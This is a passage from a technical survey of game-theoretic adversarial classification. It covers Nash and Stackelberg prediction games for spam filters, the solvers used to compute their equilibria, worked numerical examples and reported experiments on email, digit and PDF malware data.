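The uniqueness theorem does not require a particular choice of losses, so it covers a family of games. Brückner and colleagues worked out two of them in full, one based on logistic regression and the other on the support vector machine. For each, they derived a short rule for how much regularisation guarantees a single equilibrium, and they tested both on four large collections of email.

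### Nash logistic regression

Ideally, the defender would lose one unit for each message it misclassifies, and the attacker one unit for each message the filter blocks. Both of these losses jump at a score of zero, so they are neither convex nor smooth and the theorem does not apply to them. Nash logistic regression puts the logistic loss in their place. The defender and the attacker minimise, respectively,

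$$\theta_D = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{D,i}\log\big(1+e^{-y_i w^\top\dot{x}_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

$$\theta_A = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{A,i}\log\big(1+e^{w^\top\dot{x}_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_A}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\|\dot{x}_i-x_i\|^2 .$$

To apply the theorem, let $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a spam message with score $z$, the defender's loss has slope $-\sigma(-z)$ and the attacker's has slope $\sigma(z)$. For a legitimate message, both losses have slope $\sigma(z)$. The two losses have equal curvature, as the previous section noted.

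The slopes add up to $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)$ for spam, which lies between −1 and 1, and to $2\sigma(z)$ for legitimate mail, which lies between 0 and 2. Half the sum therefore stays below 1 in size, and so does $\tau$. The defender's regulariser has curvature $\lambda_D=1$ and the transformation cost has curvature $\lambda_A=1/n$, so the theorem asks for $\rho_D\rho_A>\tau^2\,n\,c_D^\top c_A$. Since $\tau$ is less than 1, it is enough that

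$$\rho_D\,\rho_A \;\ge\; n\,c_D^\top c_A .$$

If every message has weight $1/n$ for both players, then $c_D^\top c_A=1/n$ and the rule becomes $\rho_D\rho_A\ge 1$. A defender who believes $\rho_A=8$ would need to set $\rho_D$ to at least 0.125.

Legitimate mail is what makes the rule this strict, since for spam alone half the sum of the slopes never exceeds ½.

The attacker's equilibrium move has a simple form. Setting the slope of $\theta_A$ to zero gives

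$$\dot{x}_i = x_i-\frac{n\,c_{A,i}}{\rho_A}\,\sigma(w^\top\dot{x}_i)\,w ,$$

as long as the answer lies inside the attacker's permitted set. Every message moves in the same direction, straight against the filter's weights, and only the distance differs. With equal weights and $\rho_A=1$, a message that still has a score of 2 after the move has travelled 0.88 times the length of $w$, whereas one with a score of −4 has travelled only 0.018 times that length. Honest senders, whose mail mostly has low scores already, therefore change little, even though the model gives them the same freedom as spammers.

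### A smooth loss for the support vector machine

The hinge loss has a kink at $yz=1$, where it has no derivative, so the theorem does not cover it. A common remedy is the Huber loss, which replaces the kink with a piece of a parabola. Brückner shows that the Huber loss is still not smooth enough, because its second derivative jumps where the parabola meets the straight lines. Both losses also bend around $yz=1$, which makes equal curvature impossible for the reason given in the previous section.

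The Nash support vector machine therefore uses a new function, the trigonometric loss:

$$\ell(z,y)=\begin{cases}-yz & \text{if } yz<-s,\\[3pt] \dfrac{s-yz}{2}-\dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\!\Big(\dfrac{\pi}{2s}\,yz\Big) & \text{if } |yz|\le s,\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } yz>s.\end{cases}$$

The parameter $s>0$ sets the width of the bend. With $s=1$, the loss is 1 at a score of 1 on the wrong side, about 0.18 at a score of zero, and 0 at a score of 1 on the correct side. Its second derivative is $\frac{\pi}{4s}\cos\big(\frac{\pi}{2s}z\big)$ between $-s$ and $s$ and zero elsewhere. This derivative is continuous and is the same for both labels because the cosine is symmetric about zero. The attacker's loss is again the defender's loss for a legitimate message, $\ell(z,-1)$, and the regularisers are the same as in Nash logistic regression.

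The condition for a unique equilibrium is also almost the same, but the inequality must be strict: $\rho_D\rho_A>n\,c_D^\top c_A$. This is because both slopes are exactly 1 for a legitimate message with a score above $s$, so $\tau$ can reach 1. Under the logistic loss, $\tau$ only comes close to 1.

In Nash logistic regression, every altered message contributes to $w$, however clearly the filter classifies it. The trigonometric loss has the advantage that its slope is zero for messages scored more than $s$ on the correct side, so these easy examples contribute nothing, as in an ordinary support vector machine. Its drawback is that it enforces a margin less strongly. At a score of zero, the hinge loss is 1, but the trigonometric loss is only about $0.18s$. If $s$ shrank to zero, the defender could set $w=0$ and incur no loss.

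### Two ways to compute the equilibrium

If the players take turns giving best replies, their strategies can cycle, as Dalvi and colleagues found. Brückner and colleagues instead use two procedures that converge to the equilibrium whenever the conditions of the uniqueness theorem hold.

The first is a line search on the Nikaido–Isoda function. This function takes a current pair of moves and an alternative pair, and adds up what each player would save by switching to the alternative while everyone else stayed put:

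$$N(w,\dot{x};\,w',\dot{x}')=\theta_D(w,\dot{x})-\theta_D(w',\dot{x})+\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{c_{D,i}}{c_{A,i}}\big(\theta_A(w,\dot{x})-\theta_A(w,\dot{x}^{(i)})\big).$$

Here $\dot{x}^{(i)}$ is $\dot{x}$ with only message $i$ replaced by its alternative. Let $G(w,\dot{x})$ be the largest value of $N$ over all alternatives. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium, where nobody can save anything. Finding the equilibrium thus becomes a matter of driving $G$ down to zero:

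1. Start with some $w$ and the unaltered messages.
2. Compute the defender's best reply to the current messages and the attacker's best reply to the current $w$.
3. Try moving all the way to these best replies, then a fifth of the way, then a twenty-fifth, and so on, until $G$ falls by enough. In the spam tests, the required fall was 0.001 times the fraction moved times the squared distance to the best replies.
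4. Make the move and return to step 2, unless the last move was negligibly small.

When the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite, some step towards the best replies always lowers $G$. But each round takes a lot of computation, because step 2 requires solving an optimisation problem for each player, and step 3 requires solving them again for every fraction tried.

The extragradient method avoids these inner problems and uses only slopes. Moving both players downhill at once can fail. Suppose the defender's cost is $wx$ and the attacker's is $-wx$, so that the only equilibrium is at $w=x=0$. From $w=1$, $x=0$, a downhill step of size ½ leads to $w=1$, $x=0.5$, which is further from the equilibrium than the starting point. The extragradient method instead takes the slopes at this new point and applies them from the starting point, which leads to $w=0.75$, $x=0.5$, nearer to the equilibrium than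 the starting point.

The full method stacks both moves in one vector $u=(w,\dot{x})$ and uses the pseudo-gradient $g$ from the previous section. The operator $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the permitted sets with the nearest point inside. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute a trial direction $d=\Pi(u-g(u))-u$.
2. Go part of the way to a trial point $\bar{u}=u+td$, where $t$ is the largest of $1, 0.2, 0.04,\dots$ for which $-g(\bar{u})^\top d\ge 0.001\,\|d\|^2$.
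3. Return to $u$ and move against the slopes found at the trial point, to $\Pi(u-\gamma g(\bar{u}))$, with $\gamma=-t\,g(\bar{u})^\top d/\|g(\bar{u})\|^2$.

The plane through $\bar{u}$ perpendicular to $g(\bar{u})$ has the current point on one side and the equilibrium on the other or on the plane itself. The choice of $\gamma$ makes step 3 move straight to this plane, so each round brings the players closer to the equilibrium. Rota Bulò and colleagues later adapted this method to players who randomise.

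### A worked example

The smallest useful case has a filter with one feature and no offset, one spam message at $+1$ and one legitimate message at $-1$. Both messages have weight ½ for both players, and $\rho_D=\rho_A=1$. The product of the regularisation weights is 1, so the rule for logistic regression guarantees a single equilibrium.

Write $a$ for the new position of the spam message and $b$ for that of the legitimate one. Setting the three slopes to zero gives

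$$a=1-w\,\sigma(wa),\qquad b=-1-w\,\sigma(wb),\qquad w=\tfrac12\big(a\,\sigma(-wa)-b\,\sigma(wb)\big).$$

The table shows the line search starting from $w=0$. The full step passes the test in every round, so the players move all the way to their best replies.

| Round | $w$ | Spam $a$ | Legitimate $b$ | Remaining saving $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.1001 |
| 1 | 0.4011 | 1 | −1 | 0.0201 |
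| 2 | 0.4011 | 0.7688 | −1.1549 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.3887 | 0.7688 | −1.1549 | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 0.3887 | 0.7765 | −1.1516 | below 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.3894 | 0.7765 | −1.1516 | below 0.000001 |
| 6 | 0.3894 | 0.7761 | −1.1518 | below 0.000001 |

In round 1 only the defender moves, because a filter with $w=0$ gives the attacker no reason to change the data. The defender's first reply, 0.401, is the weight that ordinary regularised logistic regression gives on the unmodified data. The attacker then pulls the spam towards the boundary and pushes the legitimate message further from it, and the defender lowers the weight slightly. The values settle at $w\approx0.389$, $a\approx0.776$ and $b\approx-1.152$.

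From the same starting point, the extragradient method only reaches $w=0.099$, $a=0.993$ and $b=-1.006$ after its first round. Each round takes much less computation, but the method needs more rounds.

At the equilibrium the spam message has a score of 0.302, so the filter still catches it. The attacker would lose more by moving it past zero than it would gain. The equilibrium filter is no more accurate than the ordinary one here, since without an offset both place the boundary at zero and differ only in how steeply the score rises. With many features, the game can also change the relative sizes of the weights, and therefore which messages the filter catches.

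### The spam tests of 2012

Brückner and colleagues used four collections of dated email. The largest had 169,612 messages from an email provider, received between 2007 and 2010. The other three were 128,117 messages from public mailing lists with spam from the same years added, 108,178 private messages and newsletters, and the 75,496 messages of TREC 2007, a public test collection. According to Brückner, between 65% and 77% of the messages in each collection were spam.

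The researchers represented each message as a list of the words it contained, drawn from a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands. To keep the game small, they re-expressed the messages using kernel principal component analysis. A training set of 400 messages then needs only 400 numbers per message, and these preserve all the similarities within the set. The simulated attacker can shift a message only in directions that the training messages span, so it can never use a word that appears in none of them. Real spammers routinely introduce such words by misspelling suspicious ones in new ways.

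The first test checked the rule for uniqueness. The researchers ran the two solvers from different random starting points on 400 messages at a time, with equal weights, and measured how far apart the resulting filters were. When $\rho_D\rho_A$ was 1 or more, the filters always matched to within numerical accuracy. They still matched when the product was only a quarter of what the rule requires, so the rule was stricter than necessary in these tests, as one would expect of a sufficient condition. At larger violations, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria. The paper's text gives these violations as eightfold and sixteenfold, but the plot's key gives sixteenfold and sixty-fourfold.

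#### Guessing the attacker's costs

To use the rule, a defender needs a value for $\rho_A$. The researchers tried to estimate it by training on samples of the 2,000 oldest messages and checking the results on samples of the next 2,000, hoping that the newer messages would already show how spammers were adapting. But changing $\rho_A$ barely affected accuracy on the newer messages, although it clearly mattered on the much later ones kept for the final test. They concluded that $\rho_A$ is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the altered mail or other knowledge of the attacker. Once $\rho_A$ was fixed, they could estimate $\rho_D$ fairly well.

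For the remaining comparisons they set $\rho_A$ to 8 for Nash logistic regression and to 2 for the Nash support vector machine, because these values worked best on the newer messages across a wide range of $\rho_D$. They did not measure a spammer's actual cost of rewording messages, so the tests did not meet the assumption that both players know both cost functions.

#### Against a simulated attacker

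In the next test, the defender trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. A simulated attacker took a different sample of the same size and either left it unchanged or altered it according to the equilibrium. The table gives the average F-measure over 100 repetitions. The F-measure combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, and 1 is a perfect score.

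| Collection | Ordinary filter, no attack | Nash filter, no attack | Ordinary filter, attack | Nash filter, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Both filters in the table are forms of logistic regression. The Nash filter did better under attack in all four collections and worse without one, but the trade-off varied a lot. On the provider's mail, the Nash filter scored 0.033 lower without an attack and 0.013 higher under one, so its average is higher only if attacks occur more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing lists, the threshold is 14%. The Nash support vector machine had a better trade-off on the provider's mail. It scored 0.939 both with and without an attack, while the ordinary version scored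 0.955 without an attack and 0.928 under one.

This test favours the Nash filters, because they were designed for an attacker with exactly this behaviour and cost function. It does show that an equilibrium computed from one sample still protects against an attacker who computed it from another. The ordinary filter's performance against an attacker who knew about it remains untested, because the simulated attacker plays its equilibrium move whichever filter it faces.

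#### On later mail

The fourth test used real mail with no simulated changes. The researchers trained each filter on 20 samples of old messages, divided the later messages of each collection into 20 consecutive periods, and compared every pair of filters in every period. This gave 80 comparisons per pair. The table shows how often each Nash filter was significantly better than a rival, and then how often it was significantly worse.

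| | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Support vector machine with trigonometric loss | Worst-case support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 59 : 5 | 57 : 8 | 70 : 2 | 57 : 5 |
| Nash support vector machine | 71 : 2 | 65 : 2 | 74 : 2 | 57 : 3 |

The worst-case support vector machine is designed for an attacker who deletes up to 25 words from each spam message. The Nash support vector machine outperformed Nash logistic regression in 30 comparisons and did worse in 22.

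The trigonometric loss did not help by itself. Without the game, it did worse than the ordinary hinge loss in 53 comparisons and better in none (third column), so the advantage of the Nash support vector machine must come from the altered training messages.

The Nash models' lead over worst-case methods is less certain. In an August 2011 preprint, Brückner and colleagues had compared them with a different worst-case method, that of Globerson and Roweis. Nash logistic regression did significantly better in 22 comparisons and significantly worse in 4, and the Nash support vector machine did significantly better in 24 and significantly worse in 3. About two thirds of the comparisons showed no significant difference.

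The counts also don't show how large the differences were. The filters performed almost equally well on TREC 2007, which Brückner and colleagues attribute to the data covering only about three months, giving spam little time to change. The Nash filters did best on the provider's mail, which spans almost three years.

This test is better evidence than the simulated attack because real spammers wrote the messages. But they sent them before the researchers trained the filters, so they were not responding to these filters in particular. Spam also changes for other reasons, such as new products and new senders. The Nash filters performed better on later messages than the other filters did, but the test cannot establish that predicting the spammers' responses was the reason.

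#### What the attacker changed, and the price in computing time

Under Nash logistic regression, the equilibrium attacker added 22.5 words to the average spam message in the provider's mail and removed 31.2. It added 0.7 words to the average legitimate message and removed 1.0. The counts are not whole numbers even for a single message, because the attacker may change a feature by a fraction. Legitimate mail hardly changed in the other collections either. This fits the way most honest people write, and the researchers did not have to build it into the model. The worst-case method, by contrast, allows only deletions, and only from spam.

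They then varied $\rho_A$ while holding $\rho_D$ at $1/n$, or 0.0025 for 400 messages. As expected, the attacker made more changes as $\rho_A$ fell. But with $\rho_D$ this small, the rule guarantees a unique equilibrium only if $\rho_A$ is at least 400, and most of the values tried were far lower. The attacker's behaviour in this experiment may therefore reflect only one of several equilibria.

The Nash filters took much longer to train than the corresponding ordinary filters, up to 150 times as long with the line search. The line search usually needed only a few rounds, but each involved solving several optimisation problems. The extragradient method often needed several thousand rounds, each requiring little computation, and neither method was clearly faster overall. With training sets of 50 to 3,200 messages, the Nash filters' advantage was greatest for small and medium-sized sets and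 shrank as the sets grew. A provider with millions of labelled messages, which would face the longest training times, would therefore probably benefit least from the method.

### Later tests and an objection

Later researchers tested related games instead of repeating these experiments. Rota Bulò and colleagues tried their randomised version of the game on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files. They report a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than existing secure classifiers achieved, even against attacks that differed from those assumed in the design. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021) also includes a spam test, but with quadratic costs instead of the logistic or trigonometric loss. It compares a baseline Nash strategy with a Bayesian method, in which the defender is uncertain about the attacker's costs and averages over the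 possibilities. The Bayesian method addresses the problem with $\rho_A$, but the test does not check the 2012 results.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) raises the more basic objection that Brückner and colleagues fix the form of the classifier in advance, so the defender can choose only its weights. In that paper's game, the defender does best to set a threshold on how much the attacker would gain from an attack. Logistic regression's boundary has a predefined shape regardless of the attacker's goal, so even its equilibrium version may leave the defender worse off than a classifier designed around that goal.

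## Attackers who move second, and defenders who randomise

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the players move at the same time and that each makes one definite choice. But a spammer who can probe a filter before launching a campaign moves second, and malware authors who pad their code with random strings are randomising their moves. Other versions of the game drop one of these assumptions.

### A defender who commits first

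Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, kept the cost functions of the static prediction game but let the attacker see $w$ before altering the data. The defender therefore has to choose $w$ with the attacker's reply in mind:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\dot{x}\in R(w)}\ \theta_D(w,\dot{x}),\qquad R(w)=\arg\min_{\dot{x}'}\ \theta_A(w,\dot{x}') .$$

Here $R(w)$ is the set of the attacker's best replies, and the maximum covers the case where there are several. Bilevel problems, in which one optimisation is nested inside another, are NP-hard even if every objective and constraint is linear, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time.

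Brückner and Scheffer avoid part of this difficulty by assuming that the attacker can reach any feature vector and has a convex, differentiable loss. With the average squared distance as the transformation cost, the attacker then has exactly one best reply in feature space:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i+t_i w,\qquad t_i=-\frac{n\,c_{A,i}}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\big(w^\top x_i+t_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big).$$

As in Nash logistic regression, the attacker's changes to the messages differ only in distance, so $n$ numbers $t_1,\dots,t_n$ describe the reply. Several raw messages may share the same features, but the filter gives them the same score, so which one the attacker sends does not affect the defender. Substituting the reply into $\theta_D$ leaves a single optimisation problem in $w$ and the $t_i$. This approach requires neither equal curvature in the players' losses nor a lower bound on $\rho_D\rho_A$.

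The formality game shows why uniqueness matters less when the defender commits first. In the simultaneous version, the defender and the sender could prepare for different equilibria, and each player's loss would be almost five times as large as necessary. If the defender commits first, it has two equally good best weights, 1.15 and −1.15. The sender sees which one the defender picks and writes accordingly, so the players can't end up in different solutions. With either weight, the defender's loss is 0.36 and the sender's is 0.37.

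If the attacker has a single best reply, the defender's cost when it moves first is never higher than at the simultaneous equilibrium. The defender could always commit to its Nash weights, and the attacker would then reply with its own Nash move. In the earlier example of one spam message at $+1$ and one legitimate message at $-1$, the Nash weight was 0.389. A defender who commits first chooses 0.368, because it anticipates that a larger weight would make the attacker move the spam further. This lowers the defender's cost only slightly, from 0.5994 to 0.5991. Publishing a filter can still hurt the defender if the attacker would otherwise have guessed badly.

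The defender loses a reliable way to compute its choice. The combined problem is generally not convex, so the standard solvers that Brückner and Scheffer use may stop at a local optimum. The attacker's reply would still match the published filter, but a better filter may exist.

They tried three losses for the attacker. The worst-case loss is the defender's loss with the sign reversed. It is not convex, so the result above does not apply and the filter needs a different solver. The linear loss is the score itself, which makes every $t_i$ a constant. If the defender uses the hinge loss, the linear loss also turns the game into a known variant of the support vector machine that requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail. The third is the logistic loss, which the defender always used in the spam tests.

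The tests used the same four email collections as the 2012 study, with 80 comparisons per pair of filters. The table shows how often each Stackelberg filter was significantly better than a rival, followed by how often it was significantly worse.

| Attacker's loss | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Nash logistic regression (2009 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 69 : 6 | 57 : 5 | 16 : 14 |
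| Linear | 54 : 6 | 48 : 6 | 17 : 33 |
| Worst-case | 50 : 8 | 29 : 0 | 2 : 57 |

With the logistic loss, the order of moves made almost no difference to accuracy. But the test is weak evidence about which order is more realistic, because here too the mail predated the filters. The choice of loss mattered more, and the Stackelberg filter that assumed a fully hostile attacker was the weakest of the three.

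### When the attacker has several best replies

If the attacker has several equally good replies, the defender must decide which one to expect. An optimistic defender expects the reply that harms it least, and a pessimistic one expects the reply that harms it most. Suppose that under filter A a spammer has two equally good disguises, one causing the defender a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 3, while under filter B the spammer has a single best disguise that causes a loss of 2. An optimist chooses A, expecting a loss of 1, and a pessimist chooses B to avoid a loss of 3.

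A pessimistic defender may have no best choice. Suppose the defender picks $w$ and the attacker picks $x$, both between 0 and 1, with losses of $w+1-x$ for the defender and $-wx$ for the attacker. For any positive $w$, the attacker picks $x=1$ and the defender loses $w$, so a smaller positive $w$ is always better. But at $w=0$ every $x$ is equally good for the attacker, and the pessimistic defender assumes $x=0$, which gives a loss of 1. The defender can therefore bring its loss as close to zero as it likes but never reach zero.

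Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, object that the 2011 model assumes such ties away. In their model, the attacker chooses a probability distribution from which it draws new messages. For each word $j$ it sets two parameters, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, and a random number $z_j$ between 0 and 1 then determines the feature's value:

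$$\tfrac12\big(\tanh(\alpha_j(z_j-\beta_j))+1\big).$$

This is a smooth version of a step from 0 to 1 at $\beta_j$. If the step is steep and $\beta_j=0.8$, the word is absent from about 80% of messages. The attacker therefore works with words directly, while the features still vary continuously, as the solver requires.

Benfield and colleagues prove that an attacker who generates a single message never has a unique best reply, because replacing $(\alpha_j,\beta_j)$ with $(-\alpha_j,\,2z_j-\beta_j)$ gives the same value. Both settings produce the same message, so the tie makes no difference to the defender, and the proof leaves open whether pessimism has any benefit. Benfield and colleagues also show that the attacker's problem is not convex, which rules out the 2011 solution method.

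Their own method looks for a point where three slopes are zero: the defender's cost with respect to $w$, a combination of both players' costs with respect to the attacker's parameters, and the attacker's cost with respect to the same parameters. With $q$ features this gives $5q$ equations in $3q+1$ unknowns, so an exact solution may not exist, and the algorithm minimises the total squared error instead. Even an exact solution might not be a local optimum, because the equations are necessary conditions but not sufficient ones.

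Benfield and colleagues report that their model makes more accurate predictions than the 2011 model on later data, for both spam and fake Amazon reviews. The two models also differ in how the attacker produces data and in how the solver works, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pessimism. Their model has no transformation cost, so nothing in it limits how heavily the attacker disguises its messages. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) continues this work by limiting how the attacker may change the data.

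### Computing the defender's first move

A more general approach is to simulate the attacker's reply step by step and work out how it changes with $w$. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, illustrate this with a game that, for a single feature, has the costs

$$\theta_D = 7w+x^2,\qquad \theta_A=3(x-w)^2 .$$

The attacker's best reply is to copy the defender, so the defender's cost after that reply is $7w+w^2$, which is lowest at $w=-3.5$. The solver simulates the attacker's reply instead of using this formula. It starts the attacker at $x=0$ and takes gradient-descent steps with step size 0.1, each of which gives $x_t=0.4\,x_{t-1}+0.6\,w$. After five steps, $x$ is 99% of $w$. Differentiating through these steps shows that $x$ changes almost one for one with $w$, so the slope of the defender's cost is about $7+2w$. The defender then takes its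 own gradient-descent step, and the simulation starts again.

If the players moved simultaneously, this game would have no equilibrium. With $x$ held fixed, the defender's loss has a slope of 7 in $w$ everywhere, so the defender would keep lowering $w$ without limit. It has a reason to stop only when it takes the attacker's reply into account.

There are two ways to differentiate the simulation. The forward method updates the derivatives alongside the attacker's steps. It needs little memory, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of variables the attacker controls. The backward method stores all the steps and works through them in reverse, which is much faster but needs more memory. Naveiro and Ríos Insua's test, with 40 steps per simulation, showed this linear growth for the forward method, while the backward method's running time stayed roughly constant. Both methods require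 the attacker to have a unique best reply, and neither guarantees a global optimum for the defender.

Squared losses are an exception, because they make a global optimum feasible. Suppose the attacker wants the model to predict $z$ and minimises $(w^\top\dot{x}-z)^2+\gamma\|\dot{x}-x\|^2$. After its best reply, the prediction is

$$w^\top\dot{x}=\frac{\gamma\,w^\top x+\|w\|^2 z}{\gamma+\|w\|^2}.$$

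With $\gamma=1$ and a weight vector $w$ of length 1, the attacker moves the prediction halfway to its target. Once the length of $w$ is fixed, the prediction is linear in $w$, and the defender minimises a quadratic function over a sphere, which is one of the few non-convex problems with an efficient exact solution. The defender then only has to search over the length. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) describes the bilevel problem as NP-hard in general, even with quadratic losses, and presents a fast algorithm that finds the global optimum of the least-squares game. The drawback for a spam filter is that squared loss also penalises a spam message for scoring too high.

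### A defender who does not know the attacker's costs

All these solvers require the attacker's cost function, which Brückner and colleagues had found hard to estimate from data. In a Bayesian game, the defender instead has a prior, a probability distribution over the attacker's possible cost functions. The defender minimises its expected cost under this prior, and each possible attacker minimises its own cost.

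The expected effect of an attack over several possible attackers can differ from the effect of an attacker with average parameters. With the linear loss and equal weights, the attacker lowers every score by $\|w\|^2/\rho_A$. If $\rho_A$ is equally likely to be 1 or 4, the expected drop is $0.625\,\|w\|^2$. A defender who used the mean value, 2.5, would prepare for a drop of only $0.4\,\|w\|^2$.

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) studies such a game for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. It gives conditions on the costs under which the game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, even with uncertainty about the attacker, and compares the resulting predictor with Nash, worst-case and ordinary regression. Later work extended the existence and uniqueness result from quadratic costs to a wider class of smooth,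 convex costs.

A Bayesian equilibrium still assumes that the attacker knows the defender's prior, which is hardly more plausible than the defender knowing the attacker's costs. Rios Insua and colleagues propose dropping the equilibrium. In their approach, adversarial risk analysis, the defender uses its beliefs about the attacker's aims to forecast the attacker's behaviour, then chooses the best response to that forecast. If the moves are simultaneous, the forecast depends on what the attacker thinks the defender will do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender thinks, and so on. This regress does not arise when the attacker can see the filter, because the attacker has no need to guess. A later section describes detectors that use a prior over attackers' rewards.

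### Randomised prediction games

A defender can also choose its filter at random. An attacker who does not know which filter will be used may have to change a message more to be equally confident of getting it through. Rota Bulò and colleagues added randomisation to the static prediction game. Each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution, and its actual move is drawn from that distribution. In their version for the support vector machine, which uses Gaussian distributions, the defender chooses a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, and the attacker does the same for every feature of every message.

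The game has at least one equilibrium if three conditions hold:

- Each player's set of permitted parameters is non-empty, convex and compact.
- Both expected costs are continuous.
- Each player's expected cost is quasi-convex in that player's own parameters, which means that it never rises and then falls again along a straight line.

The support vector machine version meets these conditions. A Gaussian weight equals its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal random number, so a loss that is convex in the weight is also convex in the mean and standard deviation.

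Rota Bulò and colleagues also state that the extragradient method converges whenever the existence conditions hold, arguing that the pseudo-Jacobian is then positive semi-definite. The formality game is a counterexample to this reasoning, because its costs are continuous and convex in each player's own choice but its pseudo-Jacobian is not positive semi-definite. The method is still guaranteed to converge under the stricter conditions that ensure a unique equilibrium.

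Convexity also removes the players' reason to randomise. If a player is minimising a convex function, spreading a choice around its mean can only raise the function's expected value. For example, the penalty $\frac12w^2$ is 0.5 for a weight of 1, but averages 1 for a weight that is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Whatever the opponent does, each player's best reply, and so their equilibrium strategy, has the smallest permitted variance. In the experiments, the minimum variances were 0.001 for each feature the attacker altered and 0.000001 for each of the defender's weights.

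#### Digits, spam and malware

The researchers measured the share of attacks that each classifier detected when it flagged 1% of legitimate examples. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier altered the malicious examples by up to a distance $d_{\max}$, which the researchers raised step by step. They compared their classifier with an ordinary support vector machine, the Nash support vector machine and a worst-case version, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

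The first test used pairs of handwritten digits, 1 against 3 and 6 against 7, with 784 pixels per image and 1,000 training images. Without an attack, all four classifiers detected almost 100% of the images of the attacking digit. Under attack, the randomised classifier performed about as well as the Nash classifier on the first pair and the worst-case classifier on the second.

The spam experiments used TREC 2007, with 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages. Each classifier was trained on 1,000 messages, using 1,000 words as features, and tested on about 2,000 later ones. Only the randomised and worst-case classifiers were more robust than the ordinary support vector machine. The Nash version was not, although it had done well on later mail in the 2012 tests. The proposed explanation is that the two successful classifiers spread their weights more evenly, so the attacker had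 to change more words.

The malware test used 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files, described by 114 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing parts of a malicious file might stop it from working. The randomised and worst-case classifiers were again significantly more robust than the other two, but they detected slightly fewer attacks when the files were unaltered.

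These results show that the classifier resists an attacker who does not play the equilibrium, but two features of the tests limit what we can conclude about randomisation. Rota Bulò and colleagues tuned each method on separate validation data to maximise detection under this same kind of attack, so no method faced an entirely new kind of attack. The attacker also knew the classifier, so the tests did not measure the benefit of hiding it. The researchers leave open how the robustness relates to the use of probability distributions.

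### Mixing classifiers against a worst-case attacker

Randomising can help if the defender's loss is the share of errors, which is not convex. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Half of all messages are legitimate and lie at 0 on a line. The other half are malicious, split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any message, including a legitimate one, by up to 1, and wants as many errors as possible. The defender has two classifiers. The left one flags everything below −½, and the right one flags everything above ½.

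Without an attack, each classifier misses one of the two malicious groups, for an error of 1/4. Under attack, the attacker moves all malicious messages to 0, where both classifiers miss them, and this alone gives an error of 1/2. The rest depends on where it moves the legitimate messages:

| Total error | Legitimate messages moved to −1 | Legitimate messages moved to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left classifier | 1 | 1/2 |
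| Right classifier | 1/2 | 1 |

An attacker who knows which classifier is in use can always raise the error to 1. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the classifier for each message, either of the attacker's moves triggers a false alarm only half the time, and the error is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the attacker always moved legitimate messages to +1, the defender could switch to the left classifier and reduce the error to 1/2. The attacker prevents this by tossing a coin too. Neither player can then gain by changing only their own strategy.

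Mixing helps here only because the defender is limited to these two classifiers. A rule that never flags anything has an error of 1/2 whatever the attacker does, and no rule can do better, because the attacker can always place every message at 0. In this example, mixing improves on each of the two classifiers, but the best defence overall does not require it.

Meunier and colleagues study zero-sum games in which the attacker can move each example by a limited distance. They prove that if both players may randomise, and the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the lowest error the defender can guarantee equals the highest error the attacker can force. This value is therefore the same whoever commits first. The attacker may need to randomise when committing first, but not when replying to a known mixture of classifiers. An optimal mixture of classifiers may not exist, although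 an optimal attack always does, so the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria, to any desired accuracy.

The theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, but uniqueness is unnecessary in a zero-sum game because all equilibria have the same value, and a strategy from one is also in equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from any other. The mismatch in the formality game arose from the players' common interest, which is absent from a zero-sum game. The zero-sum model does, however, make the pessimistic assumption that the attacker wants only to cause errors.

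Meunier and colleagues also give algorithms with guarantees for a finite set of classifiers. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend the search to classifiers with continuous parameters, such as neural networks. Their algorithm keeps a fixed number of models, adjusts each one and gives more weight to those with lower losses. They prove that an idealised version running in continuous time approaches an equilibrium, with an error proportional to $1/T$ after time $T$. The proof does not directly cover the practical algorithm, which takes discrete steps and uses a limited number of models.

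### Randomising after committing first

A defender can also commit to a published probability distribution over classifiers, drawing a new classifier for every decision and keeping each draw secret. Geary and Gouk (2025) study this in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* for decisions such as loans, where every applicant wants to be accepted and may alter their data at a cost.

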